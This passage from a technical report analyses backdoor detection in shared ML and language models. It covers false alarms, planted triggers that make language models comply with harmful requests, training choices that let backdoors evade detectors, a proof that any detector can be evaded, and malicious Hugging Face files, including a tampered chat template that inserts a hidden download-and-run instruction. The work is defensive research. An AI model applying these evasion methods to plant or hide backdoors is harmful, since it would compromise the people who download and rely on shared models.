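For this reason, tampering is the better standard for judging a backdoor detector, and this report still uses "poisoned" to mean tampered with. A tester who knows that some false alarms come from exploitable models should report those alarms separately.

### Harmless triggers in every language model

For language models, the boundary is even less clear. Hughes, Xing and colleagues note in a post on the forum LessWrong that a chatbot will answer in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". The phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour, as a trigger does, yet nobody would call it an attack. They argue that a model contains a nearly endless number of such responses, so a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false alarms. They think defence is impossible unless the defender knows what the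 attacker wants the model to do.

Their experiments show that knowing the attacker's goal doesn't solve the problem either. They planted triggers that make models comply with harmful requests, then tried about 12,000 random tokens to see which had the same effect. In most of the poisoned models the planted trigger worked well, but so did many other tokens. In a small Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the tokens tested. A standard method for optimising prompts found phrases that made the models comply, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered it 42% of the time.

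A phrase that makes a model misbehave is therefore good evidence that the model has a weakness, but poor evidence that someone tampered with it. Still, defence doesn't always require knowing the attacker's goal. A detector can compare a suspect model with its clean original and ignore behaviour they share, such as the reaction to "Respond Spanish:" that all ordinary chatbots have. Khilar's weight comparison found part of a planted trigger this way, without needing information about what the trigger did.

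*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector that also relies on such a comparison. It inspects text encoders, the parts of image-and-text models that turn a caption into numbers. When a caption contains the trigger, a poisoned encoder produces nearly identical representations for all the caption's words. AMDET searches for an artificial word, a list of numbers inserted into the caption, that has this effect on the suspect encoder but not on an original that the user assumes to be clean. In one experiment, removing the comparison with the original reduced the detection rate from 97% to zero.

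Even so, the search also succeeded on clean encoders, including OpenAI's official public release of CLIP, a widely used model. When a caption contained the artificial word, an image generator that used CLIP drew almost the same picture whatever else the caption described. Wang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor feature. To distinguish it from a planted backdoor, they change the artificial word slightly in many directions and see how its effect weakens. The effect usually weakens smoothly in all directions if the backdoor was planted, while the pattern is irregular if it is natural.

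This filter helps, but many false alarms remain. The full evaluation used 1,800 poisoned encoders and 1,800 clean ones. In one of the two tests on CLIP, AMDET caught 92% of the poisoned models with a precision of 87%. If that test was also half poisoned, AMDET must have flagged about 13% of the clean models. If only 0.1% of models were poisoned, its precision would be 0.7%. AMDET raised no false alarms on SigLIP, a similar model from Google, but caught only about 79% of the poisoned versions.

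The CLIP result doesn't show how common natural vulnerabilities are in public collections, because it concerns one released model and the 1,800 clean models were the researchers' own fine-tunes of three encoders. It is also unclear whether an attacker could exploit the weakness. The artificial word is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any text, so someone who can only type captions might be unable to enter it.

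## How false-alarm and miss rates change with the models tested

Error rates often changed a lot when researchers tested the same detector on different models, but the precision formula assumes these rates are fixed.

### A lower learning rate sets off false alarms

Khilar's weight-comparison detector scores each fine-tuned model and raises an alarm if the score is higher than that of every clean calibration model. The original calibration models all shared one training recipe. Khilar then tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Two scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, causing the two false alarms among six clean models mentioned earlier.

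The likely cause is that a low learning rate changes the weights less. The detector subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's, and its baseline for a normal difference comes from pairs of clean models that had both changed by the full amount. If the suspect has barely changed, the difference consists mostly of the reference model's changes, so it looks unlike the difference between any of those pairs. Khilar gives this explanation for layers that didn't change at all, and it probably applies in a weaker form here.

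Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the run. The correction makes sense, but Khilar reports this result for the same six clean models in which the problem was found, and six are too few to confirm that the correction works. Rescaling also corrects only for the size of the changes, while clean models in a public collection differ in many other ways, such as training data and training time.

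Even without a change of recipe, a threshold set at the highest clean score produces a predictable share of false alarms. Suppose that n calibration models and one new clean model come from the same population. Each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so on average

false-alarm rate = 1/(n + 1)

For one small Qwen model, Khilar set the threshold using a single clean model. Thresholds set that way have an average false-alarm rate of 50%. Khilar saw no false alarms on Qwen, but the test was so small that this is weak evidence of a low rate. Reaching an average rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 clean calibration models, and 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999.

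### A threshold that fails on larger adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested detectors on LoRA adapters, the small added matrices that people often share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. One detector measured how unevenly the weight changes were spread across an adapter. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when all of them had rank 16 (the rank determines the size of the matrices).

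Lelle then trained six adapters of rank 8 and six of rank 32. Within each rank, every poisoned adapter still scored higher than every clean one, giving an AUC of 1.0. But the threshold from rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. The 100% false-alarm rate is rough because it rests on at most three clean adapters, but a failure like this would not show up in any AUC. This particular problem is easy to fix, because an adapter's configuration file states its rank and a scanner can keep a separate threshold for each rank.

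Changing the base model reduced the detector's performance more. When Lelle moved from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to the 7-billion version, the AUC fell to 0.65 in a test with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The random seed affected the scores more than the number of poisoned training examples did, so no choice of threshold would have helped. On a small Llama model, the AUC was 0.56. Some related weight measures separated the six Llama adapters perfectly, but Lelle could discover this only by knowing which adapters were poisoned.

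Lelle's other detector runs the adapter with various phrases in front of test prompts and checks whether any phrase changes the answers unusually often. Its threshold worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment. That is encouraging, but three of the four Llama adapters tested were poisoned, so only one could have produced a false alarm. The detector caught every poisoned adapter without false alarms when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger, and caught 83–87% when none did.

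### A pool with some unusual clean models

A public collection contains many kinds of clean model at once. Suppose 90% of the clean models resemble those in the detector's calibration set, and the detector flags 0.5% of them. The other 10% are unusual in some way, and the detector flags 10% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

Testing only familiar models would have given a false-alarm rate about a third as high. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 models, assuming that 0.1% of each group is poisoned and that the detector catches 90% of the poisoned models in both groups.

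| | Familiar models | Unusual models | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The unusual models, a tenth of the pool, produce 69% of the false alarms. The overall precision of 5.8% is also misleading when applied to any particular alarm, because an alarm on a familiar model is about 17 times as likely to be correct as one on an unusual model.

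Halving the false-alarm rate on familiar models would remove about 22 false alarms, while halving it on unusual models would remove 50. A tester who can add more clean models should therefore look for unusual ones. Random sampling is inefficient for this because only about 10 of every 100 clean models will be unusual, and there is a 35% chance that the detector flags none of those 10.

A scanner could also use a higher threshold for the unusual group. Suppose this lowers the group's false-alarm rate to 0.5% and its detection rate to 40%. The whole scan then raises about 50 false alarms instead of 145 and 8.5 correct alarms instead of 9, so precision rises to 14.5%. This seems a good trade only until attackers notice it and start publishing models that look unusual, because the scanner would detect only 40% of the backdoored models in that group.

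### Misses depend on how the attacker trains the model

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) examined three detectors of poisoned text classifiers. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while Meta Classifier learns from 100 example models to recognise poisoned ones by summary statistics of their weights.

The researchers first ran all three on 140 classifiers from round 9 of TrojAI, half of them poisoned. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

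| Detector | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% (57 of 70) | 4% (3 of 70) | 95% | 1.9% |
| DBS | 69% (48 of 70) | 17% (12 of 70) | 80% | 0.4% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% (48 of 70) | 0% (0 of 70) | 100% | at least 1.6% |

The last entry uses the 95% upper limit on Meta Classifier's false-alarm rate, which is 4.2%.

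Yan and colleagues then made their own poisoned models from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. They used two datasets, SST-2 for judging sentiment and HSOL for spotting hate speech, and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They tested three detectors, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. For each combination, they varied how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data. "Moderate" training used typical settings. "Conservative" training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. "Aggressive" training used a higher learning rate and lasted much longer.

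Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to zero.

The detectors miss these backdoors for different reasons. PICCOLO and DBS look for a trigger by changing a candidate phrase step by step to make the attacker's label more likely. After conservative training, the search can still reach the real trigger, but the trigger has a weaker effect and may not look suspicious enough. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so similar phrases don't guide the search toward it. Meta Classifier fails on aggressively trained models because their weights are far from those of the example models it learned from.

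Changing the dataset alone sometimes changed the miss rate. PICCOLO caught 81% of the poisoned TrojAI sentiment models but almost none of the poisoned SST-2 models, even after moderate training.

A large drop in the detection rate can greatly reduce precision. If PICCOLO's detection rate fell from 81% to 8% and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision at 0.1% prevalence would fall from 1.9% to about 0.2%.

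Yan and colleagues measured only detection rates in the 18 combinations, so their false-alarm rates are unknown. Meta Classifier's 100% detection rate on the hate-speech models is therefore hard to interpret, because a program that flags every model would also score 100%. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) complain that almost all work on backdoor defences has the same gap.

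A much larger study suggests that the problem goes well beyond RoBERTa. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, assembled more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data and make no assumptions about the attack. Such detectors suit public collections, where often only the model is available. Their developers had reported strong results but had rarely tested them on pre-trained models, and the study found that they fail on most of these. Zhao and colleagues improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained, so they built a new one based on how fast a model converges. They warn that the older methods create "a false sense of security", which suggests that missed backdoors are their main concern. Predicting precision would also require the false-alarm rate on clean pre-trained models, which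 can't be inferred from a high miss rate.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a detector for image classifiers and gives a mathematical limit on its false-alarm rate. The detector adds random noise many times to one picture from each class and records how often the model gives each label. It averages these frequencies over the pictures, and the highest average is the model's score. A clean model mostly gives different labels to noisy copies of different pictures, but a poisoned model gives many of them the attacker's label, which raises the score.

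To find out which scores are normal, the user trains N clean models with the same architecture as the suspect, on a small set of pictures for the same task. The detector raises an alarm if hardly any of them score as high as the suspect. With N = 100 and a significance level α of 5%, "hardly any" means five or fewer. The user may also discard a share β of the calibration scores, starting with the highest, as outliers. This lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more backdoors but may raise more false alarms. As N grows, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate approaches

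α + (1 − α)β

With a finite N, an unlucky set of calibration models can raise the rate. The third column below gives the limit, calculated from the theorem, that holds for 95% of calibration sets when N = 100. The last two columns give results for three image datasets.

| Scores discarded | Limit for very large N | 95% limit for N = 100 | Measured false-alarm rates | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
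| None | 5% | 10% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 77% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 21% | 0%, 0%, 20% | 86% |
| 20% | 24% | 32% | 0%, 0%, 25% | 89% |

The limit depends on calibration models being at least as likely as clean models from the pool to exceed any given score. Xiang and colleagues expect this to hold because the calibration models learn from little data, which tends to raise their scores. The team's measurements on four datasets agree. They also tested clean models trained on data in which one class was heavily over-represented. Twenty such models had an average score of 0.429, against 0.445 for 20 ordinary clean models, so the imbalance did not raise the average score.

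These checks used models the researchers had trained themselves. A public collection may contain clean models that score higher than the calibration models, as Khilar's slowly trained models did on a different detector. In that case, the theorem gives no limit for the collection, however many calibration models the user trains.

Even if the condition holds, a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a mostly clean pool. The strictest version of the rule raises an alarm only if the suspect outscores all N calibration models, which again gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/(N + 1). The user also needs a new set of calibration models for each architecture and task.

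Xiang and colleagues also guarantee that the detector will catch certain backdoors. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the pictures, σ the strength of the noise, and s the highest score that does not cause an alarm. Let π be the share of noisy copies that still get the attacker's label when the trigger is present, taken for the picture where this share is lowest. Detection is certain if

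Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1, π = 97.7% and s = 50%, the right-hand side is 2, so the guarantee covers every trigger smaller than that. In general it covers faint triggers that survive noise well.

Someone scanning a model doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot check whether the guarantee applies. The guarantee can also cover far fewer backdoors than the detector catches. With no scores discarded, the detector caught 75% of traffic-sign classifiers backdoored with a patch trigger, but the guarantee covered only 5% of them.

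### Why no detector can catch every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues asked whether any detector could work against all backdoors. In their mathematical model, an attacker may replace a share γ of the N training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector has to decide whether this happened, and the chance that it did is one half. The detector's risk is its probability of being wrong, which is the average of its miss rate and false-alarm rate:

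risk = ((1 − d) + f)/2

If the risk is one half, then d = f, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an alarm is no evidence of a backdoor.

They prove that if a training example can take infinitely many values, every detector has a risk of one half for some combination of clean data and attack. This is true even if the detector is given all the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples, far more than anyone scanning a downloaded model has.

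Real images can take only finitely many values, so a lower risk is possible in principle. But to keep its risk to 10% against every attack whose examples are almost entirely different from clean ones, a detector for images like those in CIFAR10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. CIFAR10 has 60,000 images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about 10 examples.

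Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result for very simple data. If an example can take K different values and the attacker's examples are entirely different from clean ones, some detector can achieve any risk above

2K × exp(−2Nγ²/K²)

With K = 10 and 10% of the data poisoned, about 26,500 examples are enough for a risk of 10%.

The impossibility result means that for each detector, somebody could design an attack that it would miss. It does not mean that some backdoor escapes every detector. In the paper's small example, a detector checks whether the data look normal when measured along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction can alter the data without changing that measurement, so the altered data pass the check. Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility" and argue that developers have to make assumptions about the attacker.

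This is compatible with the guarantees of Xiang and colleagues, which limit false alarms under a condition on clean models and cover detection only for certain triggers. But if a detector flags at most 5% of clean models and an attack reduces it to guessing, it will also flag at most 5% of the models backdoored by that attack. A single detection rate for "backdoors" therefore means little without a description of the attacks.

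## Scans of public model collections and estimates of prevalence

Nobody knows what fraction of public models have backdoors in their weights. Several organisations have scanned hundreds of thousands of models for malicious code and published counts, but malicious code is a different threat. The few published searches for backdoors in the weights of downloaded models each covered only a few dozen.

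### Malicious code and learned backdoors

Malicious code in a model file can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer that loads the model, while a backdoor in the weights changes only what the model outputs. The two attacks also take different amounts of work, since an attacker can add a few lines of malicious code to a copy of somebody else's model without training anything. Either attack could be fairly common while the other is very rare, so a count of one can't be used to estimate the other.

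Security companies often use the word "backdoor" both for harmful code in a model's files and for hidden behavior trained into the model. In JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from early 2024, the backdoor is code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's. JFrog, which sells security software, counted about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face. It also said that most supposedly malicious code there came from researchers and bug hunters showing that an attack was possible.

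Some attacks look like learned backdoors from the outside but leave the model's weights untouched. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes language models with a tampered chat template, the small program that formats each prompt before the model reads it. If the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction to download and run a script. A detector that reads only weights would miss this attack.

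### File scanners and their false alarms

Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which can run code when a program loads the file. Hugging Face helped develop PickleScan, a scanner for these files, and also displays results from outside companies. Such scanners mostly compare the functions a file uses with a list of dangerous ones. One function on the list, getattr, looks up part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but ordinary machine-learning libraries use it constantly.

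JFrog (2025) examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face and reported in March that more than 96% were false positives. The name of one flagged file included a statement that the file was benign and that any detection was a false positive.

JFrog offers a competing scanner, so it had a commercial interest in finding many false alarms. But academic work has also found many. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that getattr accounted for 91% of the dangerous functions found in a scan of Hugging Face, and that none of those uses was malicious.

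The clearest measurement comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran four file scanners on 10,000 models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. They inspected the flagged models by hand and confirmed eight as malicious. The scanners' combined precision was 1.4%, and their combined false-alarm rate was about 5.6%.

PickleScan, one of the four, had a precision of 83% on a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. At the 0.08% prevalence found in the larger sample, the same error rates would give it a precision of about 1.2%. Malware scanning of public models therefore already has the base-rate problem that backdoor scanning would have.

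Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports much larger numbers. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories (a repository is the page and set of files for one model). It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% if each model is one repository. Its scanner flags any code that could run, whatever the uploader intended, so the 3.7% is the share of models flagged as risky, not the share that attackers tampered with. Protect AI also sells the scanner, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting many problems.

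### How many malicious files the scans confirmed

Three research projects counted models that contained malicious content, not merely risky functions.

| Scan of Hugging Face | Models scanned | Malicious models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes*, collection as of July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later scan to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
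| Düzgün, whole collection in November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

The highest rate is about 300 times the lowest, mostly because the projects looked for different things. Ali and Case loaded and ran each model in isolation and recorded what it tried to do to the computer. They counted 41 models as malicious but classed only two of them as real-world malware. At least 31 of the 41 had "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and nine came from a single account. Counting only real-world malware lowers the rate from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 52,500.

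A census of weight backdoors would also have to decide whether to count demonstrations. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, downloaded two poisoned models from Hugging Face that had "backdoor" in their names. A detector should flag such models, but they don't show how often attackers try to deceive anyone, so whether to count them depends on the purpose of the census.

The rate also depends on which repositories are counted. All five models that Düzgün found were GGUF files, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held such files. The rate among those is 1 in 45,000, compared with 1 in 655,000 across all the repositories. In *Models Are Codes*, 133,058 of the 705,991 repositories contained no model, and leaving them out raises the rate from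 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 6,300.

These counts also exclude malicious models that the scans missed. In the sample of 10,000, Ali and Case's tool caught only five of the eight models they confirmed by hand as malicious. If it caught the same share everywhere, the 41 detections would correspond to about 66 malicious models. That detection rate is very rough because it is based on only eight models, and its 95% confidence limits give a total between 45 and about 170.

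Finally, a model can change after a scan. One attacker uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file, then days later changed their chat templates to ask users to run the program. An attacker could also add a learned backdoor in an update to a model that had passed its first scan.

### Searches for backdoors in downloaded weights

No one has published a census of weight backdoors in a public collection. The closest is a small experiment in *CLIBE* (2024), in which Zeng, Chen and colleagues scanned 49 text models from Hugging Face without knowing whether any were poisoned. They chose models with more than 100 downloads a month. The site had over 800,000 models at the time.

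CLIBE looks for backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure rather than specific words. It changes the suspect model's weights just enough to make the model assign a few sample texts to a chosen category, then checks whether the model also assigns other texts to that category. A backdoored model tends to do so with nearly uniform confidence, because the weight change partly activates the backdoor.

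The detector flagged three of the 49 models. Zeng and colleagues then tested each one on texts with three kinds of trigger. Two made few mistakes. The third, a filter for toxic comments, misclassified 96% of the texts in a test that used comments extended by a language model. Users had downloaded this filter more than 190,000 times in a month.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that someone planted a backdoor in the filter. They reported the filter to Hugging Face, which thanked them and recommended discussing it on the site's forum, but did not establish whether anyone had planted the behaviour. The extended comments tend to be long and repetitive, so a clean filter might also misjudge them.

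The scan therefore found one suspicious model and no confirmed case. Even if that model is poisoned, finding one in 49 is consistent with 0.05% to 11% of similar models being poisoned, and this range doesn't account for poisoned models the scan may have missed. CLIBE's false-alarm rate was between zero and 7.5% in several laboratory tests. At a rate of 5%, 49 clean models would produce about 2.5 alarms on average, so the scan's three alarms are close to what chance would produce.

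Another study of downloaded models shows that a count of alarms could be badly misleading. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 56 models that they took to be clean. The image classifiers were 20 chosen at random from the 36 on the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, and 20 chosen at random from the 32 in two popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rest were mostly text models.

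The researchers searched for triggers like those in 20 known attacks and found 315 that worked, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier give 94% of the test images the same wrong label. In a text model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed 90% of the verdicts. Existing backdoor scanners found at most 65 of the 315.

Tao and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mainly to the training data rather than to tampering. If every working trigger counted as proof of tampering, the prevalence in this sample would be 100%. The researchers presumed the models were clean because of where they came from and how they were trained, which is reasonable for official releases but would be circular in a survey of prevalence.

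### Estimating prevalence from the number of alarms

A scan can in principle reveal the prevalence without anyone knowing which alarms are correct. Let a be the alarm rate, the share of all scanned models that set off the detector. As before, p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Alarms come from poisoned and clean models, so

a = dp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

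p = (a − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The numerator is the observed alarm rate minus the rate expected from an entirely clean pool. The denominator is the alarm rate expected if every model were poisoned minus that same clean-pool rate.

Suppose a detector with d = 90% and f = 1% raises 115 alarms in 10,000 models. The alarm rate is 1.15%, so

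p = (0.0115 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0017

The estimate is 0.17%, or about 17 poisoned models. But an entirely clean pool would produce 100 alarms on average, and the count would normally vary by about 10 in either direction. An excess of 15 alarms is therefore weak evidence that the pool contains any poisoned models.

The standard error of the estimate, a measure of its typical random error, is

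√(a(1 − a)/N) / (d − f) = √(0.0115 × 0.9885/10,000) / 0.89 = 0.0012

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.24 percentage points, each way, from −0.07% to 0.41%. Prevalence cannot be negative, so the scan is compatible with between zero and about 41 poisoned models.

This calculation assumes that f is known exactly. The next table shows how the estimate from the same 115 alarms changes with the true false-alarm rate.

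| True false-alarm rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.73% | 73 |
| 0.9% | 0.28% | 28 |
| 1.0% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1.1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 1.2% | −0.06% | none |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f shifts the estimate by about 11 models. Errors in d matter much less. If the detection rate were 60% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.17% to 0.25%.

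Suppose the developers measured f by testing 1,000 clean models, of which 10 set off the detector. The standard error of f is then about 0.31 percentage points. Combining it with the random error of the scan widens the interval from 0.24 to about 0.75 points each way. Scanning all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would only narrow the interval to about 0.7 points each way, because the error in f would remain. The developers would need to test roughly 8,700 clean models to reduce the error from f to that of the 10,000-model scan.

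No detector described so far comes close to that. For example, Bulut's language model has a measured false-alarm rate of 2.2%, with a 95% upper limit of 4.07%. If that detector flagged 4% of a public collection, the estimated prevalence would be 2.2% using the measured rate but zero using the upper limit.

If clean models in the collection trigger the detector more often than those in the test, the estimator will count the extra false alarms as poisoned models. The estimator also misses any kind of backdoor that the detector never catches.

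Checking the alarms individually avoids most of this problem. If investigators can tell which alarms are correct, they can estimate the number of backdoored models by dividing the number of correct alarms by the detection rate d, and ignore the false alarm rate f. Malware researchers can do this because they can read the suspicious code. For weight backdoors, investigators have to rely on follow-up tests, and any errors in those tests carry over into the estimate.

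### Why prevalence differs between groups of models

A single prevalence figure for all public models would be of limited use even if someone measured it well. An attacker can upload a poisoned model directly from an anonymous account, but poisoning an established publisher's model requires gaining access to the publisher's account or tampering with its training data. Prevalence is therefore probably lower among established publishers' own releases than among anonymous uploads, though the publishers' training data can still contain planted examples.

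Whether a model belongs in the safer group depends on whether the publisher controls the account, so a familiar name in the title isn't enough. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May on a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. The fake had a similar name and a nearly identical description, and its code installed password-stealing software.

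Prevalence should be higher among models already under suspicion than among the rest, and it was in the malware data. In Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 models, eight (0.08%) were confirmed cases. Among the 565 that file scanners had flagged, the share was 1.4%, about 18 times as high. Prevalence estimated from flagged models would therefore be far too high for the whole collection.

Prevalence may also differ between collections, but the evidence is thin. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other sharing sites, and found no malicious ones. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have expected about 16. However, most of the Hugging Face cases were apparently demonstrations, which researchers may prefer to publish there. At the rate for real-world malware, they would have expected less than one, so finding none is weak evidence of where attackers are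 active.

### Share of models and share of downloads

The share of models that are poisoned can differ greatly from the share of downloads that deliver a poisoned model. Suppose a collection has 10,000 models and 10 million downloads, and 10 of the models (0.1%) are poisoned. If each poisoned model has 100 downloads, together they account for 0.01% of downloads. If one of them instead has 190,000 downloads, like the toxicity filter that CLIBE flagged, they account for 1.9%.

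The models found to contain malware so far have mostly had few downloads, even though an attacker gains more from a popular model. Of the 41 in Ali and Case's first scan, 35 had no recorded downloads, and the other six had 424 between them. The five that Düzgün found had 2,428. But these were mostly new uploads or demonstrations, so poisoned models might still be concentrated among those with many downloads. A successful weight backdoor could stay online for much longer because malware scanners don't look for it.

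Download counts are also unreliable for weighting prevalence estimates. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than unique users, and an attacker can inflate the number. The fake Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The security firm HiddenLayer, quoted by longform.social, considered that figure almost certainly artificial.

The relevant base rate depends on how it will be used. A platform that scans each model once needs the share of models that are backdoored, because that determines how many of its alarms will be correct. A company that wants to know how often its staff download poisoned models needs the share of downloads that are poisoned, preferably measured from its own downloads. A random sample of repositories would estimate the share of models but could easily miss a rare, popular model that affects thousands of users. CLIBE scanned only models with over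 100 monthly downloads, which brought its sample closer to what users run but left out the obscure uploads that a platform also hosts.

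## Following up an alarm with further tests

If 0.1% of models are poisoned, a model flagged by the imagined detector has an 8.3% chance of being poisoned. Someone can test the flagged model again, but how much a second test adds depends mainly on whether it wrongly flags the same clean models as the first.

### Two tests with unrelated errors

Suppose a second detector also catches 90% of poisoned models and flags 1% of clean ones, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first. In a pool of 10,000 models, the first test flags 9 of the 10 poisoned models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. The second test flags 8.1 of those 9 and 1 of those 100. A model flagged by both tests therefore has an 89% chance of being poisoned (8.1 out of 9.1). The odds rule gives the same answer, because each alarm multiplies the odds by 90:

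1/999 × 90 × 90 = 8.1

The detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because a poisoned model has to set off both tests. Raising an alarm when either test is positive would instead catch 99% of poisoned models, but it would also produce about 199 false alarms, so only 4.7% of alarms would be correct.

Requiring both alarms also saves computing time, since the second test runs only on the 109 models that the first one flagged. If the second test takes 24 hours per model, one machine can finish in 109 days instead of the 27 years it would take to test the whole collection.

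### Two tests that make the same mistakes

If half of the clean models that set off the first test also set off the second, about 50 clean models, instead of one, get two alarms. The probability that a twice-flagged model is poisoned is then 8.1/58, or 14%. The second detector still flags 1% of all clean models, so an ordinary test of it would not reveal this overlap in false alarms.

The general rule is

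odds after both alarms = odds before × d₁/f₁ × d₂/f₂

where d₁ and f₁ are the usual rates for the first test, but d₂ and f₂ are measured only among models that the first test flagged. The next table keeps d₂ at 90% and varies f₂.

| Clean models flagged by the first test that also set off the second | Second likelihood ratio | Probability of poisoning after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 90 | 89% |
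| 5% | 18 | 62% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 8.3% |

Even a weak correlation between the two tests' errors makes a second alarm much less informative. If both tests have a false-alarm rate f and their errors on clean models have correlation ρ, then the second test falsely flags a fraction f₂ = f + ρ(1 − f) of the clean models that the first test flagged. With f = 1% and ρ = 0.1, f₂ is 10.9%, and two alarms mean a 43% chance of poisoning, compared with 89% if the errors were independent.

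Measuring f₂ takes many clean models. Of 1,000 clean models, about 10 will set off the first test. If none of those 10 sets off the second, the 95% upper limit on f₂ is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 flagged clean models, none of which sets off the second test, and finding that many takes about 30,000 clean models.

In the TrojAI competition, at least half the teams misjudged the same 7% of clean models, which gives some reason to expect shared errors. However, unrelated errors could also produce that much overlap. If the round 3 list of commonly misjudged models drew on three teams, for example, it would have been about as long had each team independently flagged 17% of clean models. The stronger evidence is that the misjudged models shared features, such as heavy adversarial training or the same set of grocery reviews, that could affect several detectors at once.

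Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why combining detectors should work. According to the theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time, the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But the original theorem assumes that voters err independently. If most detectors react to the same quirk in a clean model, adding more of them will not correct the false alarm.

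Different teams' detectors made partly different errors. In round 3, a program that combined 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, while programs limited to one team's detectors scored 0.08 to 0.23 higher (worse) on average. Five of the 17 detectors, with at least one from each team, scored 0.149 together, so the other 12 added almost nothing. A second test should therefore use a different kind of detector from the first.

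### Why a working trigger is better evidence

Unlike a second anomaly score, which is another measurement of how odd a model looks, a recovered trigger lets the investigator switch the suspected behaviour on and off.

Khilar describes a backdoored model by its attack success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, and its clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger that it answers correctly. The model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger has an attack success rate near 100% and a clean accuracy of about 88%, the same as before the attack. An investigator who suspected this phrase was a trigger could put it before 20 new questions, each with a suggested wrong answer. Without the phrase, the model accepts the wrong answer at most 12% of the time, so if the phrase had no effect, the chance of the model accepting all 20 would be less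 than one in a billion billion.

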